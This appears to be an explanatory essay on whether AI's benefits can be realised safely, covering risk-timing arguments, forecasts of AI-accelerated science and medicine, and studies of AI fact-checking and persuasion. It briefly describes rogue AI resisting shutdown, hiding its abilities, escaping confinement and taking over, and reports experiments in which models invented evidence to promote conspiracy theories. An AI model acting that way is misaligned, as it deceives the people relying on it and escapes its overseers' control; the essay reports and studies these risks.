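# Whether AI's benefits can be realised safely during the transition to advanced systems

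## The question and the terms it needs

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms human experts at almost all intellectual work. Supporters hope that such systems will cure diseases, make societies richer, improve public decisions and protect people from other dangers. Critics, and a fair number of supporters, worry that nobody knows how to keep control of machines more capable than their makers, and that a mistake could kill everyone or leave humans permanently powerless. Whether AI's benefits can be realised safely is mostly a question about the transition years, when people are building these systems and learning to live with them.

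In the opening essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out two goals: Safety, which means avoiding a loss of control to AI systems, and Benefits, which means gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. In his view, the core problem is that pursuing Benefits can lead to failure on Safety. An AI able to reorganise medical research is probably also able to plan, deceive and acquire resources. Power is useful for almost any goal, so AIs with very different goals might all have reasons to seek it.

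Carlsmith calls the outcome "victory" if people both stay safe and get the benefits, and "costly non-failure" if they stay safe but go without the benefits. Carlsmith would accept costly non-failure if necessary. The world is arguably in that state today, because no superintelligence exists yet. How long it can stay there is a separate question. So is how much risk the benefits would justify, which Carlsmith leaves open.

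### Superintelligence, loss of control and alignment

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Carlsmith counts any system that is vastly better than human experts across the board, even if later systems could be much stronger. Large organisations outdo individuals at many things but do not meet this standard. Carlsmith borrows an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky: if Microsoft or Brazil had played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2000, it would probably have done little better than its single best player.

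Loss of control is a narrower term than it sounds. Carlsmith says an AI has gone rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities or escaping from the computers that confine it. In a full loss of control, rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. This could happen without any single AI planning it, if many AIs with different aims went rogue separately and kept fighting or trading among themselves while humans lost out to all of them. Humans came to dominate other species in much the same way, without any one group coordinating it.

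Some outcomes that most people would call disasters don't count as loss of control under this definition, so a plan could achieve Safety in Carlsmith's sense and still end very badly. One example is humans willingly handing their companies, courts and armies to AIs that never take anything more. Another is an AI general invading a neighbouring country on a dictator's orders.

Benefits is also a modest goal. It requires only that some humans *could* use the necessary cognitive labour for good ends, whether or not they do. The word "main" allows for routes that yield roughly the same goods more slowly, including routes that never involve building a superintelligent agent. Carlsmith cares most about what he calls transition benefits, which are not goods like curing cancer but help with making the next generation of AI safe, coordinating between rival developers, and deciding what to do next.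 This priority makes early AI valuable mainly as a means of surviving later AI.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour what its developers and users intend. Carlsmith's version of success does not require an AI to share human values perfectly or to stay safe at every future level of ability. Nor does it guarantee a safe decade, because one careful developer could solve alignment in this sense while a careless rival is about to lose control of its own system. Developers do not describe alignment as solved. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, argues that uncertainty about alignment is a reason to avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight.

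The transition is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence and society adapts to it. As of December 2026, AI already does part of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. AI's abilities remain uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (the running of trained models).

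### Dangers that accumulate and dangers that come once

Much of the disagreement about speed depends on a distinction between two kinds of risk. State risk is danger that accumulates while the world stays in its present condition. Transition risk, also called step risk, is the one-off danger of passing into a new condition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced both terms in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The entry's example of a state risk is an asteroid strike. If nobody builds a defence, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen. The entry's clearest example of a transition risk is AI. That danger begins when the change begins, and its size does not generally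 depend on how long the change takes.

State risk compounds over time. If the yearly chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe is one in a thousand, the total risk is about 1% over ten years, nearly 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. A 10% transition risk, if nothing else changes, is 10% whether people make the transition in 2030 or in 2060, and zero if they never make it. Waiting therefore helps only if people use the time to reduce the risk.

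In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model this in general form, using a hazard rate δ for the probability of catastrophe per unit of time at time t. The chance of surviving to a given date is e raised to minus the total hazard accumulated by then. For the chance of surviving indefinitely to stay above zero, that total must remain finite, so the hazard must eventually fall towards zero. A world that halts all technological progress keeps its present hazard for ever, which makes catastrophe certain given enough time. They also imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger might well fall, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again, and if this were repeated enough times, it would eventually end in disaster.

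Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster progress often lowers total risk, because the world spends less time at each dangerous stage. They limit this argument to balanced acceleration, in which protective technologies speed up along with dangerous ones. In one of their examples, safety tools improve on a fixed schedule while risky technology accelerates, and the chance of long-run survival drops to zero. They also note that the basic argument doesn't cover transition risk. If each new technology is an experiment with its own fixed chance of catastrophe, running the experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, and never running them avoids it. In the revised version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they object to earlier studies that treat stagnation as perfectly safe, and conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero.

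This seems right as an argument against stopping permanently, but it is a much weaker argument against a temporary pause. At a yearly hazard of one in a thousand, a ten-year pause lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point. If the pause cut the transition risk from 10% to 5%, the gain would be several times larger than that loss. In a minimal model that Binder published in 2021, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background hazard. Until then, another year of safety work raises the chance of survival by more than the background hazard lowers it.

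The background hazard from natural causes of human extinction is very low. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of less than one in 870,000 per year, which is small enough to ignore on any timescale relevant to AI. Man-made dangers are larger and much harder to estimate. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, reports that Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the transition risk from AI. One participant, Kenzi Amodei, disagreed. Astronomers see no sign of civilisations spreading among the stars, so some step towards doing so must be very hard to get past, and it may still lie ahead of us. A rogue AI that spread through space would be visible, so the obstacle is probably something else, perhaps a catastrophe that happens before superintelligence arrives. That is a reason to worry more about waiting. But the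 argument relies on contested reasoning about what we should infer from our own existence, and the hard step may equally be one that life on Earth passed long ago.

### Russian roulette or risky surgery

Critics of rapid development, including the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy and Stuart Russell, have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects this and compares it instead to a bypass operation for a patient with advanced heart disease. The patient has a high chance of dying during the operation but gains many years in better health if it succeeds. Without it, the patient faces a small daily chance of a fatal heart attack, which adds up over the months. Bostrom argues that humanity's present condition is like the disease, because about 170,000 people die every day from ageing, illness and other causes. Yudkowsky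 and the AI researcher Nate Soares claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

Comparing the development of advanced AI to Russian roulette assumes that the present is safe, because someone who declines to play stays healthy. It also assumes that the player has little to win and that preparation can't improve the odds, because the number of chambers fixes them. Comparing it to surgery assumes the opposite, that the patient is already dying, success is worth a great deal, and a better surgeon may become available next year. Bostrom's surgery analogy fits better on these points, since people do die, the possible gains are large, and safety research could plausibly change the odds.

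But the surgery analogy brings in further assumptions. Bostrom's patient has months to live, whereas the average person alive today has about forty years, by Bostrom's rounded figure. The patient also consents, while humanity has no comparable way to do so and its members want different things. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. The analogy also assumes a single operation. Bostrom concedes that superintelligence may arrive through many gradual advances and deployments, and uses one moment of launch as a simplification. Gradual arrival could help by giving people the chance to stop halfway, or it could mean that nobody deliberately decides whether to launch.

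The argument depends most on its assumption about whose interests count. When a patient dies in surgery, other people live on, but if superintelligence killed everyone, there would be no later generations. Bostrom's paper deliberately takes a person-affecting view, on which a choice should be judged by its effects on people who already exist. On an impersonal view, possible future people count as well, whoever they turn out to be, so the patient is humanity as a whole, which does not obviously have a fatal illness.

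An example with invented numbers shows how much these views can differ. Suppose that launching AI now carries a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that fifty years of safety work would reduce this to 2%. Suppose also that each year of waiting carries a one-in-a-thousand chance that some other catastrophe ends civilisation. Humanity's chance of surviving is then 90% if it launches now and about 93% if it waits, so waiting is better. For a person alive today, the AI and the safety research are the same, but the relevant state risk is their own death. If they have an average of forty years left to live, and we treat their risk of death as constant, it is 2.5% a year. Their chance of living to see the later launch and surviving it is then only about 28%, compared with 90% for launching now.

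Bostrom's own writing shows the same divide. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he concluded in his 2014 book that faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad from the impersonal view, because it would bring machine intelligence sooner and with less understanding, but he granted that the person-affecting view favours speed. In the 2026 paper he adopts the person-affecting view and recommends moving fairly quickly, with a short pause before full deployment. The case for hurry would weaken if doctors found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence, because people alive now could then wait much longer and would have more years to lose if a launch went wrong.

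### Three questions that people run together

An argument for or against building superintelligence usually depends on answers to several questions, and people easily take evidence for one answer as evidence for another.

One question, whether the benefits are real, concerns science, medicine and economics more than AI safety. Carlsmith points out that intelligence is not the only limit on progress, because experiments take time, infrastructure has to be built, and regulation can forbid what a machine could otherwise do. Bostrom, who expects superintelligence to deliver rejuvenation therapies, doubts that AI just short of that level would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach the whole world. Where such obstacles are the main limit, a much weaker AI might deliver nearly as much as a superintelligence, and the extra risk would bring little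 further benefit.

Whether humanity can survive the transition to advanced AI is a separate question from whether AI could bring great benefits. A superintelligence could be capable of finding a cure for ageing, yet might kill everyone first. Someone may also think the danger is small and still expect the benefits to disappoint. Enthusiasm about what AI could do for medicine is therefore no evidence about the catastrophe probability, the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, though it does affect how high a probability a person might accept.

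Carlsmith's definition deliberately leaves open who would share in the benefits. Benefits in his sense has been achieved even if superintelligence could cure cancer and nobody uses it to do so, or if a totalitarian regime controls the technology and puts it mainly to bad ends. Bostrom's comparison with surgery needs the stronger assumption that people who survive the arrival of superintelligence also receive the treatment. A patient who survives an operation keeps the extra years, but someone who survives the arrival of superintelligence may not be treated. This matters most for the people with the strongest reason to want an early launch. An eighty-year-old without savings gains from it only if the therapy arrives within a few years and reaches patients who cannot pay, but Bostrom's simplest model applies the lower death rate to everyone.

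## How advanced AI could speed up science, medicine and growth

How soon AI could deliver new treatments depends partly on how much it can speed up medical research. The most ambitious estimates start from research in general, and are based on the assumptions that skilled researchers are scarce and that AI could supply as many more as the available computers can run.

### A century of progress in a decade

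William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that once AI can do the thinking part of research as well as people can, the world will probably make a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They define a century's worth as what people would achieve in a hundred years if the number of researchers kept growing at its past rate.

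The argument starts from the difference between human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year, and the amount of thinking AI systems can do, which grows about 25-fold a year. As long as AI contributes little, its growth hardly affects total research effort. In a hypothetical example where people supply 100 units of research and AI supplies 0.1, the total grows by 6% in the first year, 60% in the second and almost tenfold in the third.

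The factor of 25 combines two trends: the stock of computers is growing, and a given computer can run more copies of an AI each year because developers keep finding ways to get the same answers from less computation. Two further trends, in the amount of computation used for training and in the efficiency of training methods, determine how capable the best models become. MacAskill and Moorhouse compiled their figures in March 2025. Newer figures appear in *Trends in AI* (November 2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

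| Yearly growth factor | March 2025 figure | Newer figure | Source of newer figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation for training leading models | 4.5 | 5 | Epoch AI |
| Efficiency of training methods | 3 | about 6 | Ho and colleagues |
| Efficiency of running a model of fixed ability | 10 | about 3.2 | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |
| Computing capacity for running AI | 2.5 | 3.3 (all AI chips) | Epoch AI |
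| Copies of a given AI that people can run | 25 | about 11 | product of the two rows above |

The biggest change is in the efficiency of running a model. MacAskill and Moorhouse based their tenfold figure partly on the falling price of matching a 2022 model, which also reflects cheaper hardware. The newer estimate removes the hardware effect and covers freely downloadable models answering graduate-level science questions. Its 90% interval is 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold, so the number of AI workers might be growing 5-fold to 22-fold a year. Even without counting the greater capability of newer models, that is far above the 4% growth in human labour. The often-repeated claim that AI labour grows 600 times faster than human labour comes from dividing 2,400% by 4%. Counting doublings per year instead gives a ratio of about 80 on the old figures and 60 on the new ones.

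The figure for training computation may be too high. Kaplan writes that outsiders have usually overestimated Anthropic's training computation, and that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than five times the estimate MacAskill and Moorhouse cite for GPT-4, which OpenAI reportedly finished training in 2022. Kaplan thinks better methods have contributed more to recent progress than bigger training runs.

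More research effort doesn't bring proportionally more progress, because people find the easy ideas first and researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse use an equation from growth economics that allows for both effects:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. With λ set at 0.75, doubling research effort speeds up progress by about 68%. With β set at 2.4, each doubling of the technology level cuts the growth rate to about a fifth unless research effort rises. Making progress ten times faster immediately requires about 21.5 times as much effort. To keep progress that fast for a decade as ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by 40% a year, a further 29-fold increase over the decade. In total, effort must rise a little over 600-fold. AI labour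 would increase that much in under three years if it grew 11-fold a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a conservative scenario in which training runs stop getting bigger and the other trends slow down. In it, research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, which yields more than three hundred years of progress by their equation.

But research needs laboratories and materials as well as thought. In a second version of their calculation, MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 70% and physical work and equipment a weight of 30%. If the physical inputs don't grow at all, thinking has to grow about 43% faster to sustain the same rate of progress, and to be cautious they raise the growth they require to 10,000-fold. This version assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment. A footnote, which they credit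 to Phil Trammell, tries a harsher assumption. Progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, because researchers eventually have little to do except wait for experiments. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress only about 13 times faster, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case is no longer clear on this assumption. The AI growth they expect exceeds their requirement by orders of magnitude, so their conclusion depends mostly on how far thinking can replace experiments.

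Another weak point of the conservative scenario is its assumption that AI methods keep improving after training runs stop growing, when many improvements help only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to one change, the switch to the transformer design used in today's language models. It finds that at small scales, a decade of better methods may have produced only a 20-fold gain, against an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection in principle but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and scale changes little in that time. Davidson is guessing about how companies measure, and asks them to publish the data. Kaplan's figures give Davidson's view some support,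 since Anthropic's models improved a great deal in 2026 without enormous training runs.

A century of progress in a decade would also be an average across all fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could happen with no progress in medicine if mathematics, computer science and simulation-based fields moved fast enough. Patients would then benefit little. Progress in mathematics has come early, with AI systems proving several conjectures in 2026 that had been open for decades.

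Economic growth also faces a gap between ideas and goods. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to close it by building more robots and factories without waiting for human workers. In one of their illustrations, a $100,000 robot works five times the hours of an employee on $50,000 a year and pays for itself in under six months. In another, automated factories take two years to build, three-quarters of them make further factories, and the total doubles about every two and a half years. Both illustrations depend on robots that can do most skilled manual work, which MacAskill and Moorhouse say do not yet exist. Measured income also might not grow as fast as output. Farming became far more productive, but its share of US output fell below 1% because people spent the savings on other things.

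### Amodei's case for biology

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into the five to ten years after what he calls powerful AI arrives. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the forecast. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes powerful AI as a system that can work alone for weeks, direct laboratory equipment through a computer, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

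Amodei doesn't think intelligence is enough by itself. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots, and in the same way a laboratory that is waiting for cells to grow gains little from more geniuses. He lists several things that would hold AI back:

- Experiments take time. Cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal studies months, and human studies years.
- Good data are missing. Biologists have plenty of measurements, but few that isolate one effect from everything else going on in a cell.
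- Living things are complicated, so it is hard to change one part of the body's chemistry with predictable results.
- Human rules slow things down, especially the regulation and bureaucracy around clinical trials.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

All of these limits except the physical laws might loosen over time. AI could, for example, develop cell cultures that replace animal experiments, or help to redesign trials. Amodei therefore expects these limits to constrain AI at first, but expects AI to gradually find ways around many of them.

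Amodei draws on the history of biology's tools to argue that progress in the field is limited by a shortage of intelligence. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of progress in the field. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. For example, scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. Amodei concludes that a large supply of brilliant researchers could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold.

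This is reasonable evidence that good ideas were scarce, though hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. People remember CRISPR because it worked, and forget ideas that looked just as promising but failed after a decade of work. Amodei doubts that research could speed up even further, to a century of biology in a single year, because some experiments have to follow others and the first attempt often fails.

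Amodei argues that much of the delay in clinical trials comes from testing drugs with small benefits. The average new cancer drug extends life by a few months, and it takes a very large trial to detect so small a benefit and weigh it against side effects. Drugs that work well are approved faster, as the COVID-19 vaccines were, in nine months. Amodei thinks a year from start to finish is realistic for a very good drug.

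Ageing is the hardest case for this argument because a treatment's full effect takes decades to appear. Bostrom's argument for launching superintelligence early relies heavily on rejuvenation therapies, so the benefit that would most justify haste is also among the slowest to test. Amodei says better animal models, cell models or simulations could predict the results, but researchers would first have to validate those models, and the most direct way to do that is to observe how people age.

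### How one slow step limits the whole

Suppose that a new drug takes four years of laboratory research and then six years of human trials (round numbers for illustration). If AI makes the laboratory research 100 times faster, that stage takes about two weeks, but the total only falls from ten years to slightly more than six, which is 1.7 times faster. Making the AI a million times faster would barely change this. If a fraction f of the original time can't be shortened, the process can never become more than 1/f times faster. A tenfold speed-up here would require cutting the trials from six years to less than one, so Amodei's forecast depends on something close to his one-year trial.

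Running many projects at once can produce more treatments, but it doesn't make the first one arrive sooner. If a thousand AI-designed drugs enter six-year trials together, patients still wait six years, but then they may get hundreds of new drugs. That would be a huge gain for diseases where any of many independent ideas might work. It helps much less when each attempt depends on the results of the last. Three successive rounds of six-year trials take eighteen years, however many drugs are in each round. Shortening each trial to one year would reduce the total to three. Trials also need willing patients, doctors and hospital beds, which extra computers don't supply.

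MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that if experiments became the bottleneck, it would be worth using millions of years of AI thinking to choose the best ones and learn as much as possible from the results. Investors would also pay for more laboratories, and robots could eventually staff them. This seems right for expensive experiments, but it is less convincing for ones that are simply slow, such as checking whether a treatment causes cancer ten years later.

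### Why adoption could take decades

Even a finished and approved invention can take a long time to have much effect. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They treat the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations as separate stages. Rapid progress in methods does not necessarily speed up the later stages, which depend on how fast people learn, firms reorganise and laws change.

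Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a central steam engine with an electric one and left everything else in place. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when independent researchers checked it in a hospital.

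The argument is weaker where AI can do the reorganising itself. A sufficiently capable AI could redesign a factory and train the staff, which an electric motor couldn't do. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a country which adopted quickly would gain so much that others would feel pressure to follow. Amodei notes that new medicines have an unusually good record of reaching patients once regulators approve them. So some benefits will probably spread faster than others. A pill that cures a disease can be distributed through existing pharmacies, while better diagnosis by AI may require hospitals to change who makes decisions and who is liable for errors. How fast that happens will depend on more than AI's skill or popularity. Scientists are still adopting the tools. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 17% of biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledge using a language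 model, though some users may not mention it.

### Evidence from drugs, workplaces and classrooms

Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) found in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* that 21 of 24 such drugs passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety. This is well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about normal. The samples are small, but the results suggest that AI became good at designing safe molecules before it became good at identifying which biological process to target.

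One of the most advanced examples is rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule, and went from one to the other in about 18 months. More than four years later, in 2025, it published the results of a 12-week phase 2 trial in 71 patients. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in those on a placebo. This is encouraging, but fewer than twenty patients received that dose, and the trial was too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

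AI research is a better place to look for large gains, because it involves no patients and few regulators, and researchers build their own tools. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

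*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that doubling the pace of AI progress probably took a much larger gain in research labour. Progress comes from bigger training runs as well as better methods, so methods have to improve two to three times faster for the overall pace to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or roughly four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at about ten. Anthropic's staff give a similar figure of about twelve, but that figure relies on their own impressions. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date,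 but people can still misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Anthropic had good reason to buy more computers for experiments as its researchers sped up, and that AI itself then accounts for less than half of the acceleration. In the model Tadepalli uses, ten times the labour with no extra computers makes software progress only about 3.5 times faster. If experiments limit progress this much in software, they probably limit it more in biology.

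In ordinary workplaces, the measured gains are smaller and the evidence is older. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, with the largest gains among the less experienced. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, combined surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers with official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the records showed no significant change in earnings or hours. Both studies cover tools much weaker than those of late 2026, so they provide little evidence of what current systems could do. The Danish study does show that saving time on tasks can have little effect on pay.

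Teaching offers a cleaner test, because researchers can randomly decide who gets an AI tutor. Three trials from 2026 had very different results. In Sierra Leone, teachers led classes in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. That gain would move an average student to about the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between students.

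*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested the online learning service Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Scores rose slightly, by about as much as they do with Khan Academy alone, and students seldom used the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at a US university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

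The three results can't be compared directly, because a maths test after eight weeks measures something different from a final grade. Google DeepMind was also testing its own company's product. But differences in how well the tutors could explain the material are unlikely to account for all of the variation in results. In Sierra Leone a teacher made sure that students used the tutor, whereas most students in Tennessee didn't use theirs. The university students may have used theirs to get through coursework without learning the material, though the fall in grades doesn't prove this. A more capable tutor would not by itself have led the Tennessee students to use it, and the university students might have learned even less with one if they were relying on it to do their work.

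## How AI could improve decisions and reduce other dangers

If AI compresses decades of research into a few years, governments will have much less time to decide how to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining that the events of 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. AI could perhaps help people think well under such pressure. It could also reduce dangers that have little to do with AI, such as natural pandemics. But the abilities behind nearly all of these uses could also be used to cause harm.

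### Checking facts

An AI fact-checker looks for evidence about a claim and returns a verdict with links to its sources. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that good checkers could prevent failures of cooperation caused by trusting the wrong people. A checker can fail if it relies on bad sources or misinterprets the evidence.

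The US broadcaster NPR tested six leading chatbots in July 2026 with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by China, Iran, Russia or their allies. Half of the questions were neutral, and the rest assumed the false story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search engines, even though NPR counted a search as a failure only if every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either.

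These stories were fairly easy to check because NewsGuard had already investigated them. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes where reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful. Local voting rules are a harder test because they vary by place and change between elections.

Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers seven AI services and 63 close races in the US midterm elections. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The services failed to answer 32% of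 voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web.

Some of these mistakes start with other AI systems. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses across the United States. The chatbots often made mistakes by citing inaccurate websites that also seemed to be partly AI-written. AI-written text can therefore make AI fact-checking worse, unless developers give their systems a better source. OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships to supply official election information, but these did not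 prevent serious errors.

How much such errors matter depends on what people would have read otherwise. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports randomised trials by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which 2,858 people researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups became better informed by almost the same amount, even when the researchers had told the chatbot to be persuasive. The trials covered broad topics, such as immigration and vaccines, on which plenty of good material has been published. A chatbot is therefore probably a reasonable way to learn about a policy debate, but a poor substitute for the election office when someone needs to know a deadline.

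### Changing minds, for better or worse

A fact-checker improves decisions only if people accept its corrections. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this on people who believed conspiracy theories, whom many psychologists had expected to resist evidence. Participants described a theory they believed and explained why. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, then argued against it over three rounds, answering each person's own reasons, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Participants' ratings of their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, equivalent to a drop from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and the effect was still there two months later.

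In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the study, attached a formal warning to it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported the problems themselves. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data for samples of 748 and 1,346 people, which still showed an effect of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two separate experiments. The effect therefore seems real, although the original paper reported some details incorrectly.

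The same technique can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100 when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had about the same effects. People rated the AI that misled them as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against the theory.

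When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the rise shrank to 4.6 points, while the fall stayed at 11.0. Some of the remaining harm came from true statements that left out important context, which a fact-checker would struggle to flag. In another experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 promoted the theory in at least 88% of conversations. GPT-5.2 did so in only 21%, and participants who talked to it ended up 14 points less convinced of the theory. All four models were highly capable, so the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them.

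There is also some evidence that truth has an advantage when people speak in public. The researchers asked participants to write a social media post and say whether they would publish it. Arguing against a theory cut the proportion of people willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points, whereas arguing for it raised that proportion by less than nine points with any of the models. A second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims also reduced belief in the theory to below its starting level. But the researchers knew who had been misled, and nobody would know that in ordinary life.

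Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes an AI persuasive in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Models told to offer facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told simply to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, perhaps because a model that has to produce many facts soon runs out of true ones.

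The same study suggests that keeping the best models away from propagandists would not be enough. The researchers had a small, freely available model draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, matching that of a much larger commercial model.

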